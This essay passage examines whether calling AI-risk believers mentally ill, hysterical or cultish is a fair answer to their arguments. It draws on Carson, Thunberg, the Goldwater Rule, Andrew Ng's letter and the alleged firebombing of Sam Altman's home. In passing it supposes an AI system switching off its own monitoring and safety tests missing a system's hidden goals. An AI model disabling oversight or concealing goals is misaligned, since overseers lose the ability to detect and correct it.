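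President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported Carson in 1963 and recommended phasing out persistent pesticides. Later research showed that DDT made some birds lay eggs with shells so thin that they broke. The US government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and the number of nesting pairs of bald eagles outside Alaska rose from about 400 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 by 2007, helped by other protections. The evidence on cancer is less clear. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic, but it found only limited evidence from studies of people. Researchers had to study the birds and the cancers separately, and calling Carson hysterical would not have helped them predict either result.

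On 23 September 2019 the commentator Michael Knowles said on Fox News that if the climate movement were about science, scientists would lead it instead of politicians and "a mentally ill Swedish child". He meant Greta Thunberg, who was 16. She had spoken publicly about having Asperger's syndrome (a form of autism) and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and about becoming depressed at 11. Autism is not a mental illness, although the other two conditions are. Another guest rebuked Knowles on air, and Fox News apologised to Thunberg and called his comment disgraceful. Knowles later said he was objecting to adults exploiting a child, an objection that could be right or wrong whatever happens to the climate.

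Thunberg had told the United Nations that day that the world could emit less than 350 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide if it wanted a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. Her figure came from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. In 2021 the panel published a new estimate of 400 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, so hers was somewhat too low. The error came from the earlier estimate, which scientists had since improved, and had nothing to do with her health. The limit was close, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 degrees warmer than the late nineteenth century.

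### Losing credibility because of a label

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. She is right, and he never properly considers her evidence.

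Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in 2017 that people with psychiatric disorders are especially vulnerable to this injustice, because others tend to assume that illness makes them unreliable about everything. Most conditions affect some judgements much more than others. A severely depressed engineer may wrongly believe that her colleagues despise her, yet still read a test result correctly. If she reports that an AI system switched off its own monitoring, her employer should check the system's records. If he ignores her report because she takes antidepressants, he may miss a dangerous fault.

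A colleague can fairly discount the engineer's forecasts if they have repeatedly been too gloomy during episodes of depression, because that judgment is based on her record. The employer ignored her report because of a stereotype. That was not a good reason, so he wronged her even if the system turns out to be safe.

Calling someone mentally ill can also harm a person who has no relevant disorder. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, whose husband was running President Nixon's re-election campaign, told reporters that the campaign was involved in dirty dealings and that a guard had held her prisoner in a California hotel. Nixon's aides spread the story that she was unstable and a drunk. James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, confirmed her account of the hotel in 1975. When a clinician mistakes a patient's true but unlikely story for a delusion, psychologists now call it the Martha Mitchell effect.

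### What a fair count would need

The history so far includes one panic that experts explained correctly and several people wrongly called ill or hysterical. Someone with different sympathies could easily have chosen more panics and fewer vindicated scientists. Scott Alexander makes this objection to people who argue that AI is safe because some earlier fear, such as that of coffee, came to nothing. Other fears were justified, and people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. To show that a new alarm is probably false, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

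Alexander admits his own side makes a similar mistake. Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One expert's bad prediction does not show that superintelligence is possible, any more than one groundless fear shows that it is safe. Alexander thinks an example picked at random would be weak evidence, and one picked to support a side would be almost worthless.

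Lists of familiar technologies that once frightened people almost automatically leave out real dangers. In a 2023 public debate, Yann LeCun mentioned earlier fears about writing, the printing press and trains, all of which people still use, partly because they turned out to be safe enough. Such a list won't include hydrogen airships, which people stopped using for passengers after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

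If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. For this reason, *Memetic Judo #1*, a post written to answer people who dismiss believers as doomsday prophets, treats past failures as only weak evidence against a new prediction. If people had made ten independent predictions of extinction, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten would fail would be about 35 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be about 90 percent. A visitor from another planet who found people still alive could therefore favour the lower figure by about 2.6 to 1. People on earth could not have observed any other outcome, and philosophers disagree about whether they can draw the same conclusion. Even if they can, ten failures don't show that the eleventh prediction has a negligible chance of coming true.

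This objection doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters, which would leave plenty of survivors to confirm them. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but that didn't happen.

Critics and believers also disagree about which alarms were false. Will Petillo, who contributed a short tally of expert warnings from memory to the same post, judges similar histories very differently from Landau-Taylor.

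| Warning | Palladium | *Memetic Judo #1* |
|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | Failed, because food became more abundant | False, but not really a prediction of doomsday |
| Nuclear war | Would be devastating but would not end civilisation | True, averted by cooperation, and could still happen |
| Damage to the ozone layer | One of several pollution problems that industry solved | True, and averted by cooperation |
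| Climate change | Real, but popular fears of an uninhabitable planet are baseless | Probably true if nobody had acted, and probably mostly averted |

Much of this disagreement comes from warnings about what will happen if people do something. No country has fought a large nuclear war, so nobody has seen whether one would cause a nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor thinks that smoke from later fires has discredited the theory, but in 2022 Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Governments heeded the warning about the ozone layer and restricted the chemicals responsible. That warning was not a false alarm, because the restrictions prevented the predicted harm.

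In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases for the European Environment Agency in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. They concluded that only four were clearly false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still unsure. But they counted only alarms that had led to regulation, and none of these was about human extinction, so we can't use their result to estimate how often warnings like those about AI are false.

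A fair count would start with a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could take every warning of a major technological danger that appeared in certain newspapers and scientific journals between, say, 1950 and 1990. They would decide in advance what would count as each warning coming true, and separate out the warnings that people acted on. One team would record whether contemporaries had called the people giving the warning hysterical, ill or cultish. A second team would judge the outcomes without seeing those records.

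Suppose researchers found 200 past warnings, 40 true and 160 false, and that contemporaries had called 80 of the false ones hysterical. If contemporaries had also called 20 of the true ones hysterical, the label would be no evidence that a warning was false, because 20 percent of the warnings called hysterical would be true, the same as for all 200. If they had called only eight of the true ones hysterical, the label would be useful evidence, because only 9 percent of the warnings given it would be true. A critic who collected only the false alarms called hysterical would have the same 80 examples in both cases, and couldn't tell from them whether the label was useful.

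## How to tell a fair observation from an evasion

Nobody has made such a count, so anyone who hears that a believer is anxious, deluded or in a cult has to judge the remark on its own. Five questions help, and the answer to the first determines how much the others matter.

1. What does the speaker conclude from the person's state of mind? The speaker may conclude that the person needs help, that their testimony should count for less, or that their claim about AI is false. Sleepless nights can justify offering help. To discount testimony, the speaker needs evidence that something has distorted the person's judgement. No state of mind is enough to show that the claim is false.
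2. Has the speaker answered the argument? Lewis's rule puts this before any explanation of the believer's mistake. If the critic has not answered the argument, the remark about the believer's health may be all that the dismissal rests on.
3. Is there evidence of the condition in this person? It might be something the person has said about their health, behaviour that other people saw, or a medical examination. Alarm about AI can't be the evidence, because the critic would then be reasoning in a circle.
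4. Would the explanation fit equally well if the danger were real? An anxious person may be alarmed in either case. If so, explaining the alarm only returns the hearer to where she began, at 10 percent in the invented example.
5. Would the critic accept the same reasoning about their own side? Someone who says that fear distorts believers' judgement should ask whether hope, or shares in an AI company, might distort a sceptic's. If the critic thinks the cases differ, they should be able to say how.

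LeCun does well on the first question because he accepts that fear is no reason to dismiss a risk. Andreessen and Hamiel do better on the second question than on the third, since both offer some answer to the argument but neither shows that any particular believer is ill.

### Diagnosing people one has never met

American psychiatrists have had a professional rule about the third question since 1973. During the 1964 presidential election, the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the about 2,400 who replied, 1,189 said he was unfit, 657 said he was fit, and 571 said they didn't know enough to answer. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

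The agreement of 1,189 psychiatrists was much weaker evidence than it sounds, because four in five of those the magazine contacted didn't reply, and those who did were mostly judging a stranger from the same speeches and news reports. Another 571 declined to judge him, which was the best answer.

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) later adopted the Goldwater Rule. If a journalist asks about a public figure, a psychiatrist may explain psychiatric matters in general, but may not give a professional opinion of that person without examining them and getting their permission. The APA reaffirmed the rule in *APA Reaffirms Support for Goldwater Rule* (2017), when some psychiatrists were commenting publicly on President Trump's mental state. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How four past APA presidents morally justify the Goldwater Rule*, the ban covers psychiatric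 descriptions as well as diagnoses. A member therefore couldn't avoid the ban by calling a researcher "paranoid" and denying that this was a diagnosis.

The rule binds only the association's members. Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* points out that other organisations and professions may set their own standards. An investor or a columnist who calls Jacob Coxon deluded doesn't break the rule. But a columnist who has never met Coxon has no more evidence than a psychiatrist who hasn't met him, and usually much less training.

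The main objection to the Goldwater Rule is that it can silence people who have something important to say. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) sets the APA's wish to keep psychiatry credible against a psychiatrist's right to speak out when a high official seems unstable. In a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a member of the World Mental Health Coalition describes warning from late 2016 onward that Trump would mismanage a crisis. In March 2020 the coalition urged that he leave office or at least lose influence, to prevent deaths from COVID-19. The writer considers those warnings accurate and complains that the APA denounced them.

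This objection has some force, because millions of people have to live with a president's decisions and can't require him to see a psychiatrist. But both the coalition's critics and its supporters could examine his decisions without a diagnosis. Even if the forecast was accurate, it didn't confirm the coalition's view of his mind, since a mentally healthy president can also mismanage an epidemic. In AI, the objection would be strongest when applied to an executive who controls a powerful system. It is much weaker when applied to a researcher who can only try to persuade people, because the people he is trying to persuade can ask for his reasons.

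### Andrew Ng's letter on incentives

Andrew Ng's 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch is mostly about incentives, but he also describes a psychological process. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. After a few such steps, he says, some feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said earlier.

The letter's subtitle, on why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", calls the danger unrealistic before Ng explains anyone's motives. But he doesn't claim that those motives prove the danger is unrealistic. Since motives are hard to guess, he prefers to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open source (software that anyone can use and modify).

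In this letter, he doesn't answer the argument for AI risk. He describes the idea that AI might take over as "based less on science than science fiction", but he doesn't say which step of the argument he rejects. Lewis would have told him to do that first.

Ng names nobody who became more alarmist for the sake of attention, so readers can't check his observation. If he had named someone, they could compare that person's statements over time with the size of the person's audience. They would also have to allow for improvements in AI over the same period, which might have given the person good reason to worry more. Ng is more specific when he mentions a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. If he is right, legislators had reason to be careful with that backer's testimony, but the conflict was no reason to think the bill was bad.

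The incentives Ng lists would exist whether or not AI was dangerous. A company with a dangerous product could use the danger to impress investors, and someone who had given a correct warning would feel pressure to repeat it. His list is therefore a reason to rely less on warnings from people who profit from them, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are false.

Ng partly applies his own reasoning to himself. He encourages people to be open about their motives and says he strongly supports the AI community and open source. But he doesn't list the incentives that companies selling AI have to play down the danger, and he invests in such companies himself. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so he too may feel obliged to stay consistent. He could fairly reply that readers should judge his arguments and ignore his investments, but the people in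 his letter could just as fairly ask to be judged on their arguments.

Overall, the letter is a fair warning about testimony, despite a subtitle that assumes what he would need to show.

### A friend who notices the insomnia

Suppose a man tells a friend that he has slept four hours a night since he read that AI might kill everyone. She suggests that he leave his phone in another room, get up at the same time every day, and see a doctor if this doesn't help.

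She has concluded only that he needs sleep, and his account of his nights is good evidence for that. She hasn't answered the argument for AI risk, but her advice would suit him whether or not AI is dangerous. She could give the same advice to a company founder who lay awake worrying that new regulations would ruin him.

A therapist can also question the man's reasoning without judging whether AI is dangerous. If the man feels that skipping the news for one evening could make him miss a chance to prevent the catastrophe, the therapist can ask whether reading it at three in the morning has ever helped him prevent anything. If he puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent but talks as if his children were certain to die young, the therapist can point out that by his own estimate they will probably survive.

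Sometimes the distress is mainly about something other than the forecast, such as loneliness. One psychotherapist's patient, a scientist at an AI laboratory, lived far from anyone who shared his concern about AI risk, and his relatives were only mildly interested when he raised the subject at his aunt's birthday party. He constantly checked what people were posting about AI safety. A therapist could help someone like him with his loneliness even if they disagreed about every question in his field.

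The friend could be kind and still evade the argument. If he asks whether she thinks he is wrong about AI, answering that he is exhausted changes the subject. If she doesn't know, she can say so. She also shouldn't promise that he will stop believing in the danger once he has slept. Some people get better and keep the belief, and he might refuse treatment if he thought its purpose was to change his mind.

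### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on 10 April 2026, setting fire to a gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Court documents describe his writings as warning of "impending extinction", and police say he had a list of AI executives' names and addresses. In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). He also faces federal charges.

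Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and asked for an evaluation, which the judge granted. At a bail hearing later that month, she said he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report. According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home will remain*, Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in custody to protect the public.

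On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) quotes Ward as saying he "needs care and not to be caged", but reports that the defence was not seeking diversion at that stage. Ward said he was in acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the prosecution had enough evidence for a trial.

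His state of mind matters in these proceedings because attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and psychosis might affect whether he formed one. It might also affect whether he should be in prison or in hospital. But the court does not have to decide whether AI will cause human extinction. He had no right to firebomb a house even if he was right about the danger, and if he was wrong, he may still have been too ill to bear full responsibility.

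The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman seems to have believed that AI would probably destroy humanity. Some scientists who have never threatened anyone believe this too. A commentator might conclude that the attack shows what sort of people fear AI, and Fortune's headline for the report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, encourages this by calling him an "AI doomer". But the commentator would still have to answer the scientists' arguments.

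This case has better evidence of illness than critics usually have, although most of it comes from the defence, which has an interest in presenting it. Even if the defendant was psychotic in April, he might have formed his belief about AI while he was well. His psychiatrist's notes and the date of the podcast interview in which he spoke about the danger might help establish whether the belief or the illness came first.

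Psychosis could explain the attack equally well whether AI is dangerous or safe, so the attack isn't evidence either way. Supporters of faster AI development would surely see this if a psychotic man attacked a PauseAI organiser because he thought she was delaying a cure for cancer. They would condemn him and go on arguing, correctly, that AI might help to cure cancer.

The case matters more to the claim about harm. Abrams attributes the attack to Moreno-Gama's belief about AI, and Ward to a mental health crisis. Both could be partly right, since an illness might have led him to act violently on a belief that many peaceful people share. If so, campaigners have reason to consider how their words affect people who are unwell.

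### A believer who questions her own motives

A researcher at an AI safety organisation may notice that her salary, her friendships and her sense of importance all depend on AI being dangerous. She can ask herself the same five questions.

She should conclude that she may be a worse judge of the danger than she thought, but not that it is imaginary, because she would have the same job and friends if it were real. To find out whether she can still defend the argument, she could write down the step she finds weakest and ask a well-informed sceptic to attack it.

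She also needs evidence about herself, and could record her estimate every Sunday along with how well she had slept that week. Suppose that after six months her estimates average 30 percent in weeks when she slept badly and 20 percent in weeks when she slept well. Tiredness may be raising her estimates. But alarming news could also have kept her awake and given her a good reason to raise them, so she should check whether the difference persists in weeks without much news. If it does, she has learned that tiredness affects her estimate, but not which figure is closer to the truth.

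The hardest part may be treating the other side fairly. She may have assumed that an engineer at an AI company doubts the danger because his shares would lose value. If she discounts his opinion for that reason, she also has to discount her own because of her salary.

People can also use self-examination to claim authority. Her assurance that she has examined her motives should add little to her credibility, and less than her records and the sceptic's comments would, because people rarely detect their own biases by looking inward.

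Critics can also abuse her honesty. If she publishes her doubts and an opponent quotes them as a confession that the movement is irrational, other believers will learn to keep theirs private. People who never questioned themselves would then look more reliable than those who did. Ng's advice to be open about one's motives can work only if opponents don't treat each disclosure as a victory.

### Using "Bulverism" to avoid a complaint

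Believers can also evade, by calling a legitimate concern about a person or group Bulverism. Suppose an organisation asks a donor to trust its forecasts about AI. She finds that it previously gave ten events an 80 percent chance each, and only three happened. If the events were independent and each did have an 80 percent chance, three or fewer would happen less than once in a thousand times. When she asks about this record, the director tells her to stop Bulverising and address the argument.

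The organisation's staff asked the donor to rely on their judgement, so she looked at how good it had been. She hasn't assumed that they are wrong about extinction or offered a theory about why they believe what they do. The director's complaint would be fair if he had given her a written argument and she had refused to read it because of the failed forecasts.

The charge is even less relevant when the complaint is about conduct. If a woman reports that a senior member of a rationalist group harassed her, the other members may reply, correctly, that some critics use such stories to discredit work on AI safety. But they should still find out whether he did it. They can do so without accepting the word "cult" or changing their minds about AI.

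After the attack on Altman's home, two organisations that warn about AI responded more directly. The Future of Life Institute said that intimidation had "no place" in the debate, and PauseAI said the suspect had no formal ties to it, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026). These statements addressed the violence and a possible connection to the suspect, which people had good reason to ask about. PauseAI's statement doesn't rule out informal contact, so a reporter could still fairly ask whether the suspect had taken part in its online discussions.

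Abrams describes how Ziz LaSota, the leader of the Zizians, came to see AI as a threat and to embrace violence, but she adds that LaSota doesn't represent rationalists as a whole. Here too, a rationalist could dispute Abrams's account of how the group became violent. But accusing her of the genetic fallacy would be a mistake, because she doesn't use the killings to argue that AI is safe.

Some critics combine a sound complaint with a bad inference, for example by saying that a group protected an abuser and that its fears about AI are therefore nonsense. The group should investigate the abuse and reject the inference. If it only rejects the inference, it leaves the harder criticism unanswered.

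### Rewriting a dismissive sentence

A commentator might write this about an AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 40 percent:

> He is obviously having a breakdown, so we can ignore his warning.

With the necessary facts, the commentator could write this instead:

> His last five AI forecasts were too gloomy, so I give his 40 percent estimate little weight. But I still have to answer his argument that safety tests can miss a system's hidden goals.

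The commentator now cites a record that readers can check instead of guessing about the researcher's health, and uses it only to discount the researcher's estimate. Even if the researcher had said publicly that he was ill, the commentator wouldn't need to mention it, because the five forecasts are better evidence of how the researcher judges AI. A commentator who didn't know about those forecasts would have to leave out the first half of the sentence and start work on the second.
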